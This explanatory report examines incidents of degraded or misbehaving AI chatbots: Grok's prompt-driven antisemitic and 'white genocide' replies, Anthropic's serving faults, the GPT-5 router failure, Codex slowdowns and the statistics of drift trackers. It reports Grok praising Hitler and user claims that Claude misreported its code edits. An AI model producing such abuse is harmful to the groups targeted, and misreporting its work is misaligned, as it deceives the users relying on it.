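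The published prompts let outsiders see the weekend edit within days, and many people blamed it. One of its lines told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that line on Tuesday. But xAI blamed three other lines, which it said code elsewhere in the system had added. If that is right, someone who read only the current prompt on GitHub would not have seen all the instructions that reached the model. To rule out such a fault, xAI would have had to publish the full text the model received.

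### Counting public replies

Viral posts did not show how many replies were affected. The median Grok reply in *Asking Grok*'s sample had 44 views and no likes, so users would have shared only a tiny part of what Grok wrote. But they could search X for the rest, and several people offered counts. On May 14, Passionfruit wrote that Grok had posted dozens of replies about South Africa in the past hour. In July, Reichlin-Melnick said Grok had used the stock phrase hundreds of times. On July 21, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

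The letter gives no method for its count. The obvious method, searching Grok's replies for the phrase, would also count replies in which Grok only explained the phrase to users who had asked about it. The count also cannot show how common the bad replies were without the total number of replies Grok wrote in the same hour.

A better method would be to draw random replies from each hour and have people read them. Suppose Grok normally mentions South Africa in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and an edit raises this to 1 in 10. A sample of 100 replies from an hour before the edit would usually contain no mentions, and a sample from an hour after it would contain about ten. Chance would almost never produce that difference. By repeating the count for every hour, an outsider could also find when the change began and ended. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4o, because its conversations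 were private.

Migliarini and colleagues sampled Grok's conversations in a similar way, though for other purposes. They took up to 300 conversations from each six-hour period in May and about 150 from each in July. At the July rate, the 16 hours of the July update would give about 400 conversations. If 1 in 100 conversations had gone wrong, a sample of that size would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^400).

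Their results nevertheless show little sign of the events of July 8. The program flagged only 0.09 per cent of Grok's replies over the seven months, and classed none of them as a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers could collect them, which makes their figure a lower bound. The program may also have missed coded phrases that contain no offensive word. *Asking Grok*'s sample also leaves out deleted posts.

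xAI had good reason to delete abuse that anyone on X could read, but the deletions also removed the best evidence of how common it had been. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) notes that users' screenshots preserved some of the deleted replies. As with Bing Chat, the screenshots show that such replies existed but not how common they were.

### Who changed the instructions, and why

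Outsiders saw both changes themselves and could date them to within hours, but they have little beyond xAI's word on who made them and why. Neowin notes that the company did not disclose who had made the May edit, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders also cannot check that the May edit was unauthorized. On the day of the replies, Gizmodo guessed that they had something to do with Musk's recent posts about South Africa, which was reasonable but based only on timing and subject.

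xAI gave more detail about the July episode. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, wrote to members of the House of Representatives in August that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" that affected only the bot on X, according to Jewish Insider. Musk had described the problem differently on July 12, writing in a post quoted by Maginative (2025) that he had spent hours trying to solve it with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

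Both can be right, since the old instructions may have triggered the replies while the model's training on unfiltered text had made it able to write them. xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model would then explain why Grok changed on July 8, but not why a few lines about tone were enough to produce praise of Hitler. An outsider with access to Grok 3, the model then in use, could have tested this by giving it the same threads with and without the three lines and counting the abusive replies. That soon became impossible on X, because Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9. PolitiFact notes that he had planned the launch before the incident.

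Lim also wrote that xAI carried out extensive evaluations before any update. If these tested the model with its intended prompt, they could easily have missed this fault, because the old lines would not have been there. Even with the lines in place, polite questions outside any thread would have given Grok nothing extreme to imitate. The July 21 letter asked whether testing before the update had shown any sign of antisemitism. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the letter, later said that xAI had answered none of its questions, according to her office.

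## August and September 2025: serving faults in Claude and ChatGPT

Grok's bad replies in May and July 2025 were public and stopped within a day. The faults that Claude's users began to notice that August were much less visible, because most of the affected replies still read normally and many users never got one. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the software that runs its models, and the oldest had been active for a month when the company deployed a fix. OpenAI also had a serving fault that August. The day after it launched GPT-5, it said that a broken router had made the model seem less capable.

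### Complaints that sounded familiar

Claude's users had made similar complaints a year earlier. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a Reddit post claiming that Claude had been dumbed down, a view many users shared. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the company had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the software that ran it. Outside tests supported him. aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024) plotted every comparable run of aider's programming benchmark since the model's launch and found no noteworthy decline, only the usual variation of about 2 per cent between identical runs. The runs used the API, so they could not rule out a change in the web app, where at least one user said the problem was.

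The complaints of August 2025 sounded much the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who found Claude "significantly dumber" and said it had ignored its own plan. Others said it lied about the changes it had made to their code. Sceptics blamed the users, pointing out that models do worse in very long conversations and that a growing codebase gets harder to work on. Both effects are real and can occur without any change to the model.

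Some reports were more specific. On the forum Hacker News, data-ottawa wrote that Claude had for months used a tool that described the user's database tables, but in early August stopped recognising the tool unless the user mentioned it. Later, Claude's Sonnet model began inventing columns. A report from someone who repeats one task every day is better evidence than one from someone whose project keeps growing, because less has changed on the user's side. But data-ottawa had already seen the dates on Anthropic's status page, which may have influenced their memory of when the trouble started.

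Anthropic disclosed the faults in stages. On August 29 it posted a notice about two of its largest models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged faults in Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5, and three days later the company added Opus 3. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gave the full explanation on September 17.

### Short requests on long-context servers

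A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers even though the requests were short. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

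Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse replies to short requests. The cause may have been the method used to enlarge the context window. Some methods change how the model tracks the position of each word, which can help with a million tokens but slightly worsen results on short text.

The company deployed a fix on September 4 and listed the problem as resolved in its September 9 notice. But according to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until September 16, and it did not reach Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud customers use Claude, until September 18. After reading that the fault was over, data-ottawa said it was "definitely not resolved", and may well have been right.

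### Thai characters in English replies

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On August 25 it misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. A change meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

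The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic finished reversing the change. It resembled the ChatGPT fault of February 2024, but it usually corrupted only a few tokens of a reply. Thai text in an English answer is plainly a fault, but syntax errors are much weaker evidence because models also make them when the servers work properly.

The Opus notice of August 29 almost certainly describes the same fault, since the models and dates match. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) preserves the text, which dates the fault in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated that it lasted 56.5 hours and found the admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

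### How the most probable token could disappear

The third fault was in Anthropic's sampling code. Before choosing each token, the code ranks all possible tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 per cent, and discards the rest. This method, called *top-p sampling*, prevents the code from picking any of the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

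Ranking the whole vocabulary is slow, partly because Anthropic's models are spread over tens of chips or more. The company therefore used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may make small mistakes among the improbable ones, where they should hardly matter. A hidden fault in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be left out.

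Suppose Claude has written "The capital of France is" and the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Normal probability | Probability if "Paris" goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 0% |
| the | 6% | 60% |
| a | 3% | 30% |
| Lyon | 1% | 10% |

The code rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which makes "Lyon" ten times as likely as before. Usually, though, the code would pick "the", and the model could carry on with "city of Paris". The reader would notice nothing, and a test that checked the final answer would mark it correct. But in a program, a single wrong bracket or variable name can make the whole program fail.

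Anthropic had found a related problem in December 2024, when a rounding mismatch caused its TPU code to occasionally drop the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits, but the compiler moved some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, if one step recorded the highest probability as 0.4012 while another had stored the same token's probability as 0.4004, a rule that keeps only tokens with at least the highest probability would discard that token.

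The company worked around the problem in December and rewrote the code in August to remove the cause. The engineers then took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, not knowing that it had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k.

Anthropic dates this deployment to August 25 in its summary of the fault and to August 26 in its detailed explanation. The later date is more likely, because the company's timeline mentions deployments on both days and its status notice gives August 26 as the start of the Haiku 3.5 problem.

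The fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, and it depended on what the chip had computed just before and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. Staff then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and reversed the change there on September 12. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model too. The postmortem is more cautious than the September 9 notice, which had stated that the fault affected Sonnet 4.

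### Why users contradicted one another

| Fault | Model | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the fix complete by September 16 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
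| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 | Not published |
| Missing top token (suspected) | Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | Not published |

On August 30, Sonnet 4 users could encounter both misrouting and corrupted output, while Opus 4.1 was, by Anthropic's account, working normally. Exposure also depended on where people bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 1 in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either platform. If each request was routed independently, a developer who sent 1,000 requests through Vertex AI had less than a 0.4 per cent chance of having any misrouted. The same number sent through Anthropic's own service would almost certainly have included at least one misrouted request, even at the original rate of 0.8 per cent.

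The same person's experience could change from one session to the next. *Anthropic's Claude 4 issues & limits are a cautionary tale* (2025), a developer's blog post from September 2, describes one Claude Code session that got through a tricky rewrite of existing code and another that forgot its context. Chance alone could explain this difference, but so could Anthropic's "sticky" routing, which meant that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too.

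Suppose 1,000 users each send 45 requests, and 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers. If every request has the same independent chance of being misrouted, each user has a 30 per cent chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992^45), so about 300 people are affected, most of them once. If instead each user's requests fall into three sessions of 15, and all the requests in a session go to the same server, about 360 requests are still misrouted, but they affect only about 24 people, who each get 15 in a row.

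Those 24 people would be sure that Claude had got worse, and the other 976 would be just as sure that it hadn't. With independent routing, most of the 300 would probably dismiss one poor reply as bad luck. A fault of the same size is therefore more likely under sticky routing to produce angry, detailed posts and to draw replies from people who see no problem.

Anthropic reported that about 30 per cent of Claude Code users who made requests "during this period" had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The match with the 30 per cent in the example is a coincidence. Anthropic did not define the period or publish how many requests these users made, the misrouting rate varied, and requests were not routed independently of one another. The figure also does not measure how badly people were affected, since it counts someone with one misrouted message the same as someone with a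 hundred.

Some complaints remain unresolved. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post by a user who paid $200 a month for Claude, says that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. The post does not say when this happened. If it was between August 25 and 28, the fault that corrupted output might explain it. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 on September 9, but its postmortem lists no later fault in that model.

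### Why Anthropic took a month to find the faults

Anthropic said the early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, and a calculation with invented rates supports this. Suppose 5 per cent of Sonnet 4's replies are poor even when everything works, and half of the misrouted replies are poor. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests then raises the overall share of poor replies from 5 to about 5.4 per cent. A tester would have to score roughly 60,000 replies from before the fault began and as many from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. When misrouting peaked at 16 per cent of requests, the share of poor replies would have been about 12 per cent, and some 230 replies from each period would have been enough.

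Anthropic's evaluations still missed the decline. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as the Paris example illustrates. It also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Where it ran them probably mattered too, because an evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error, however many questions it contains. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that answer real users.

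Engineers often could not see the bad replies because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict their access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Thousands of people might see a screenshot on Reddit, but it could still give the engineers little to work with, whereas a report through Claude Code's bug command could give them the conversation itself.

When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Other events could also have increased the number of complaints, even if Claude's replies had not become worse. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* mentions new limits on Claude Code use that took effect on August 28, and the notice about Opus appeared on the 29th. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, pointed out that Anthropic's trouble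 also coincided with the rollout of GPT-5, which he considered the first rival model since June 2024 to feel truly competitive with Claude for writing code.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic should have caught the compiler fault before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, on "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. A unit test could have compared the shortcut's results with those of an exact ranking, a far more direct check than asking Claude questions and grading the answers. But the test would have had to cover the batch sizes and configurations that triggered the fault. Anthropic has since switched to exact ranking, which is slightly less efficient.

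### The theory of deliberate degradation

Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. Some suspected throttling at busy times, and others thought the company had swapped in quantized versions of the models. Some circumstantial evidence supported the theory. Anthropic was tightening usage limits just as the complaints peaked, and its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, admitted on LinkedIn to capacity problems for much of July and August, according to InfoQ. In its Opus notice, Anthropic also acknowledged that it often changes its systems to improve efficiency and throughput.

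Anthropic denied the theory in its September 9 notice and again in the postmortem, where it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* repeated that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models.

The details of the faults mostly support the denial. The misrouting began more than three weeks before the new limits. Sending short requests to servers built for a million tokens is an unlikely way to save money, and putting Thai into English replies would not save any. Anthropic also acknowledged the Opus fault on August 29, although *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* accuses it of staying silent until Sam Altman drew attention to the complaints in September.

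The users were partly right about efficiency, however. The corrupted output came from an attempt to make the servers faster, and Anthropic used approximate top-k because it was quicker than an exact ranking. Server load may also have affected quality by accident, because the compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which vary with load. A user of Haiku 3.5 could therefore have been right that replies were worse at some hours than at others, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. This is an inference from the description of the fault, and Anthropic published no figures by time of day.

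Outsiders could have tested part of the theory by sending the same few hundred programming tasks to Anthropic's API at busy and quiet hours and comparing the scores. A consistent drop at busy hours would have contradicted the company's denial, at least in its broadest form. Sending the same tasks to Vertex AI at the same time would have provided a control, since almost no requests there were misrouted. Testers would have had to spread the tasks over many sessions, because with sticky routing a single session might have been entirely good or entirely bad. Independent trackers later tried to measure coding models regularly.

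Such a test cannot show why a score fell, and nobody can run it after the fact. An outsider would need Anthropic's records to rule out deliberate savings in August 2025. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* had demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. The postmortem gave some percentages and most of the dates, but no logs, so the denial still depends largely on Anthropic's word. The evidence that users had received worse replies is much stronger, because the company had little to gain by inventing three embarrassing faults.

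### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that a router automatically chose among several versions of GPT-5 and could add a "thinking" mode for harder problems. Many users were disappointed, and Sam Altman responded the next day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that he said the same in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where he called the failure a "sev", engineers' slang for a serious incident.

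Altman did not say where requests went while the switch was down. If they all went to a fast model without thinking, the effect could have been large. Suppose 30 per cent of questions are hard, and the fast model gets 40 per cent of those right while the thinking model gets 90 per cent. Both get 95 per cent of the easy ones right. Then 6.5 per cent of answers would be wrong with a perfect switch, and 21.5 per cent if every question went to the fast model, although neither model had changed. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by thezvi, quotes a user who found that GPT-5 without thinking was no better than GPT-4o, but that GPT-5 with thinking was better than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

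Altman made the statement in two places, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) and other outlets reported it, but all these reports rely on his account. A status entry preserved in IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025) separately records about six hours of elevated errors on August 7, which fits Altman's "a chunk of the day". But the entry does not mention the router, and errors usually mean failed replies, not weak ones, so it may describe a different problem. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5 had worked worse than intended on launch day, but Altman did not give the share of requests affected or the exact hours.

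The failure explains only some of the complaints. Willison thought the biggest complaint was the loss of GPT-4o, which was unrelated to the switch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. Like Bing Chat's first users, those who complained about quality had no earlier version of GPT-5 to compare it with. Altman also promised to adjust how the switch selected models, which suggests it had sometimes selected badly even when it was working.

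OpenAI acknowledged its fault within a day, perhaps because engineers can detect a failed component much more easily than 0.8 per cent of requests going to the wrong servers. It also promised to show users which model had answered them, which would help them notice a failed switch between models. This would not have helped Claude's users in August, because Sonnet 4 still answered the misrouted requests.

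## October 2025 to January 2026: testing complaints with measurements

In autumn 2025 users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, made complaints much like those Claude's users had made in August. Codex runs in a command-line program or a code editor, where it reads and edits a developer's files and starts other programs. OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, and over the following weeks more and more users wrote that Codex had got worse. The company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. In January 2026 a daily test of Claude Code, run by outsiders, appeared to show a decline. In both cases, how much the measurements can show depends on whether they could have detected a change of the size that users were complaining about.

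### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

The complaints described many different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, people wrote that Codex hung inside their editor, got stuck on simple tasks, or had been good as a preview but "almost unusable" since its general release. A hang could come from an outage or a slow program, so readers could not tell from posts like these which part of the system was at fault.

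OpenAI published its findings on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025). It reported that neither its main product metrics nor its employees' own use had given any immediate evidence of a decline. One of the team's early steps was to move all internal use to the setup that customers had, so until then at least some employees had been using a slightly different system from the people who complained. This makes the employees' experience weaker evidence against a decline.

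The team also improved the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the machine that had run it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. To narrow down the possible causes, they removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A smaller group then spent a working week thinking up explanations and testing them one at a time.

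One possible explanation was faulty hardware. The engineers trained statistical models to test whether hourly user retention varied with the hardware, the server cluster, the time of day, the version of Codex and other factors. Retention is an indirect measure of quality, because people also stop using Codex for unrelated reasons such as lunch, so the engineers also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. They found slight problems on some older machines, a finding the retention data partly supported, and took those machines out of service.

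*Compaction* may explain more of the complaints. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex asks the model to summarize it, clears the window and continues from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that Codex did worse the more often it compacted a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. The overall failure rate could therefore have risen without any change to the model. OpenAI did not publish the rates, but it improved how Codex handled repeated summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

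The most clearly confirmed complaint was that replies switched language mid-sentence, in one published example from English to Korean. Codex sometimes restricts which tokens the model may choose, to make the output follow a set format. A bug in this restriction produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. At a rate of 0.25 per cent, a user who ran 100 sessions would have had about a 22 per cent chance of encountering it (1 − 0.9975^100).

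Users had also noticed long waits. OpenAI found that response times had improved overall, but that the model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits. The model also sometimes deleted and recreated a file it had failed to edit, which could cause problems if it was interrupted partway.

The engineers found no significant problems in their other checks. They reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model and found two extra line breaks in the text describing the model's tools, which they concluded had no effect. They also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, with and without web search, and two months of changes to the prompt, and saw no decline in performance.

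OpenAI said it had "not found a conclusive large issue" and blamed a combination of changing behaviour and small faults. This makes a single large fault affecting everyone unlikely. OpenAI did not publish its scores or the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how small a decline its evaluations could have detected.

### A fault that the investigation missed

Codex did have another fault at the time. On October 1, OpenAI released version 0.43.0 of the command-line program with a security measure that deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to any program it starts. Scientific software uses some of these variables to find its fast mathematical libraries. When they were missing, the software often ran slower code, or used the computer's main processor instead of its graphics chip, without giving an error message.

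In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named johnzfitch describes tracing the problem to that change and reporting it on January 8, 2026. The report included a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of the slowdown. One mathematical benchmark took about 2.7 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. An engineer merged a correction the next day, and OpenAI thanked the user in its release notes, which acknowledged "10x+ performance regressions". According to the note accompanying OpenAI's *fix*, the company had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

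OpenAI's October evaluations had covered versions from before and after this change without revealing it, probably because the fault appeared only on computers with certain library setups, which the test machines may not have had. The fault also slowed down the programs that Codex started, so a test that scored only the final code could miss it unless a program ran out of time.

The fault might explain some of the slow tasks that users reported in October, though nobody has shown that it did. It cannot explain complaints from before October 1, and it affected only a minority of setups. OpenAI ran a serious investigation and found no large fault, but some users still had a program running ten times too slowly.

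### MarginLab's tracker and the fault of January 2026

Codex users had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own tests, but Claude Code users soon had an outside one. A group called MarginLab set up a tracker after Anthropic's postmortem on the serving faults of August and September 2025. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it is not affiliated with the companies that make the leading models. Each day, the tracker ran Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in which an assistant has to change real software and automatic tests check the result. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* adds that MarginLab ran the tasks directly in Claude Code, without its own harness. The tracker therefore measured the model and Anthropic's harness together, as a customer would experience them.

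On January 29, 2026, the tracker became a popular topic on Hacker News, and Frontpage has a copy of the discussion. The average pass rate over the previous 30 days was roughly 54 per cent, down from a baseline of 58 per cent, and MarginLab marked the fall as statistically significant. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, thanked users for the report and wrote that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28.

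It would be easy to take this reply as confirmation of the tracker's result, but the sums don't work. The effect of a few bad days on a monthly average is

(number of bad days / number of days in the average) × fall on each bad day

Two bad days out of 30 could not have lowered the average by 4 points. The baseline pass rate was 58 per cent, so even if Claude Code had failed every task on both days, the average would have fallen by only 3.9 points. If January 28 is counted as a third bad day, the pass rate would still have had to fall by 40 points on each day, to 18 per cent.

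The daily scores had not fallen that far. A commenter pointed out that their 95 per cent intervals, about 14 points either way, nearly always included the baseline. Three days at 44 per cent, the lowest score whose interval would still include 58, would have lowered the monthly average by 1.4 points. Another commenter noticed that the graph began on January 8. If the average covered only those three weeks, the scores on two bad days would still have had to fall by about 42 points each to produce the drop in the average.

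Anthropic confirmed a fault, so users who noticed trouble between January 26 and 28 may well have been right. But the fault cannot account for most of the month's decline, which must have come from chance, an unusually high baseline or some earlier change. Thariq did not describe the fault's effects. When another user asked whether Anthropic had internal tests for such declines, he said it did, but that harnesses were hard to evaluate because people used them for different tasks. The company had since added tests for this fault.

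Users' impressions did not settle the matter. One person who used Claude Code for about eight hours a day thought it was getting better, while another felt that the model had gone back a generation. The operator of an unrelated AI product recalled many times announcing a change that had not actually gone live, after which users immediately wrote in to say that the missing quality was back. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that such impressions should be treated with caution, because an announcement can change what people notice even when the software stays the same.

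### How many runs a small decline takes

A pass rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If every run independently has a probability p of passing, the standard error of the pass rate over n runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95 per cent of results will lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. With p = 0.58 and n = 50, the standard error is 7 points and the margin is just under 14. Claude Code should pass 29 of the 50 tasks on an average day, but a day with only 23 passes would be unremarkable.

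A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-Bench-Pro follows, objected in the discussion that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. Posting as ofirpress, he recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, as many as MarginLab completed in one or two months. MarginLab estimated that its 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so his proposal would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

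He also said that overloaded servers could affect the scores. Another commenter replied that a tracker should include that effect. This seems right for a test of what customers receive, because customers whose requests reach an overloaded server also get worse results.

The objection about sample size is strongest for the daily scores. Thirty days of tests make 1,500 runs, for which the margin is only 2.5 points, so a fall of 4 points looks significant. But this treats the baseline of 58 per cent as exact, and a commenter named crazygringo objected that the baseline was itself an estimate, with its own error. The margin for the difference between two measured pass rates is

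1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the baseline also came from 1,500 runs, the margin is about 3.5 points and the fall is still barely statistically significant. If it came from 500 runs, the margin is 5 points and the fall could easily be due to chance.

| Runs | Time needed at 50 a day | Margin if the baseline is exact | Margin between two periods of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.7 points | 19.3 points |
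| 350 | 1 week | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,500 | 30 days | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 4,300 | 86 days | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that MarginLab later listed its thresholds as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These are close to or slightly below the values in the third column, which suggests that MarginLab still did not allow for error in the baseline.

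A tester planning such a comparison also has to think about *power*, the chance that the test will detect a change that has really happened. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80 per cent power, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, if the runs are independent. A fall from 58 to 55 per cent takes about 4,300 runs per version. That is 86 days of testing before the change and 86 days after it, by which time the company will probably have changed something else. A fall from 58 to 44 per cent takes only about 200 runs per version, or four days.

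A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day can therefore detect a collapse within a week, but it can hardly detect a loss of 3 points. Such a loss is realistic, since Anthropic attributed one of about that size to a single prompt change in its April 2026 account of further complaints about Claude Code.

### False alarms and paired tests

Testing every day produces false alarms even when the product has not changed. At the 5 per cent level, each day has a 1 in 20 chance of one, so a year of daily tests produces about 18. Roughly half of these will look like declines and half like improvements. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95^30), and users are more likely to share a graph on a day it shows an alarm.

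To compensate, a tester can demand stronger evidence each day by dividing the 5 per cent among 30 daily tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below about 5 per cent, but it widens the margin for a day of 50 tasks from 14 points to about 22, so the tester will miss even more real declines. Monthly averages don't avoid the problem either. Today's 30-day average shares 29 days of data with yesterday's, so one unlucky week can keep the average down for most of a month and look like a lasting decline.

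Another tracker, AI Stupid Level, combines evidence from successive days. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes using Page-Hinkley detectors, which keep a running total of how far each day's score falls below the earlier average, minus a small daily allowance. Good days lower the total and bad days raise it. The detector triggers an alarm once the total is far enough above its lowest point.

Suppose the pass rate is normally 58 per cent with a daily standard error of 7 points, the allowance is 2 points, and the alarm threshold is 45. If the true rate falls to 53 per cent, the running total of shortfalls grows by about 3 points a day, and the alarm comes after about 15 days on average. If the true rate does not change, false alarms come about 14 months apart, by a rough calculation. A separate test each day would detect the same fall on only about one day in nine and would falsely report a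 decline about nine times a year.

On November 13, 2026, AI Stupid Level reported no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5, based on 50 to 52 days of history in coding, reasoning and tool use. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a decline its detectors could have caught in that time.

Testers can also reduce the noise by comparing the same tasks before and after a change. The formula for the standard error treats each run as a random draw from a large pool of easy and hard tasks, but a tracker with a fixed set uses the same tasks every day. Suppose Claude Code always passes 25 of the 50 tasks, always fails 17, and has an even chance at the other 8. Its average is still 58 per cent, but only the results on those 8 tasks vary, so the daily margin shrinks from 14 points to about 5.5. Some of the daily dips in MarginLab's graph could therefore have been stronger evidence of a change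 than the wide intervals suggested. However, a change on 50 fixed tasks is weaker evidence about coding in general.

In a comparison of two versions, only the tasks with different outcomes provide evidence of a change. If 6.5 per cent of tasks pass only with the old version and 3.5 per cent only with the new one, the pass rate has fallen by 3 points. The number of pairs needed for 80 per cent power is about

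(1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − f²) / f²

where d is the share of tasks with different outcomes, here 0.10, and f is the fall, here 0.03. The answer is about 860 tasks, each run once with each version, in place of 4,300 runs per version on unrelated tasks. The gain depends on the two versions agreeing about most tasks. If their results on each task were independent, d would be about 0.49 and the formula would give 4,300 again.

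Pairing could also help to find the cause of a drop. MarginLab always used the latest release of Claude Code, so its score could fall because of the harness or the model. One commenter wanted to see the same model tested in a constant harness. If a frozen older version of Claude Code kept its score on the day the newest version lost points, the harness would be the likely cause. If both scores fell together, the cause would more likely be the model or the servers. Another commenter suggested adding an open-weight model as a control, which would expose problems in the test itself.

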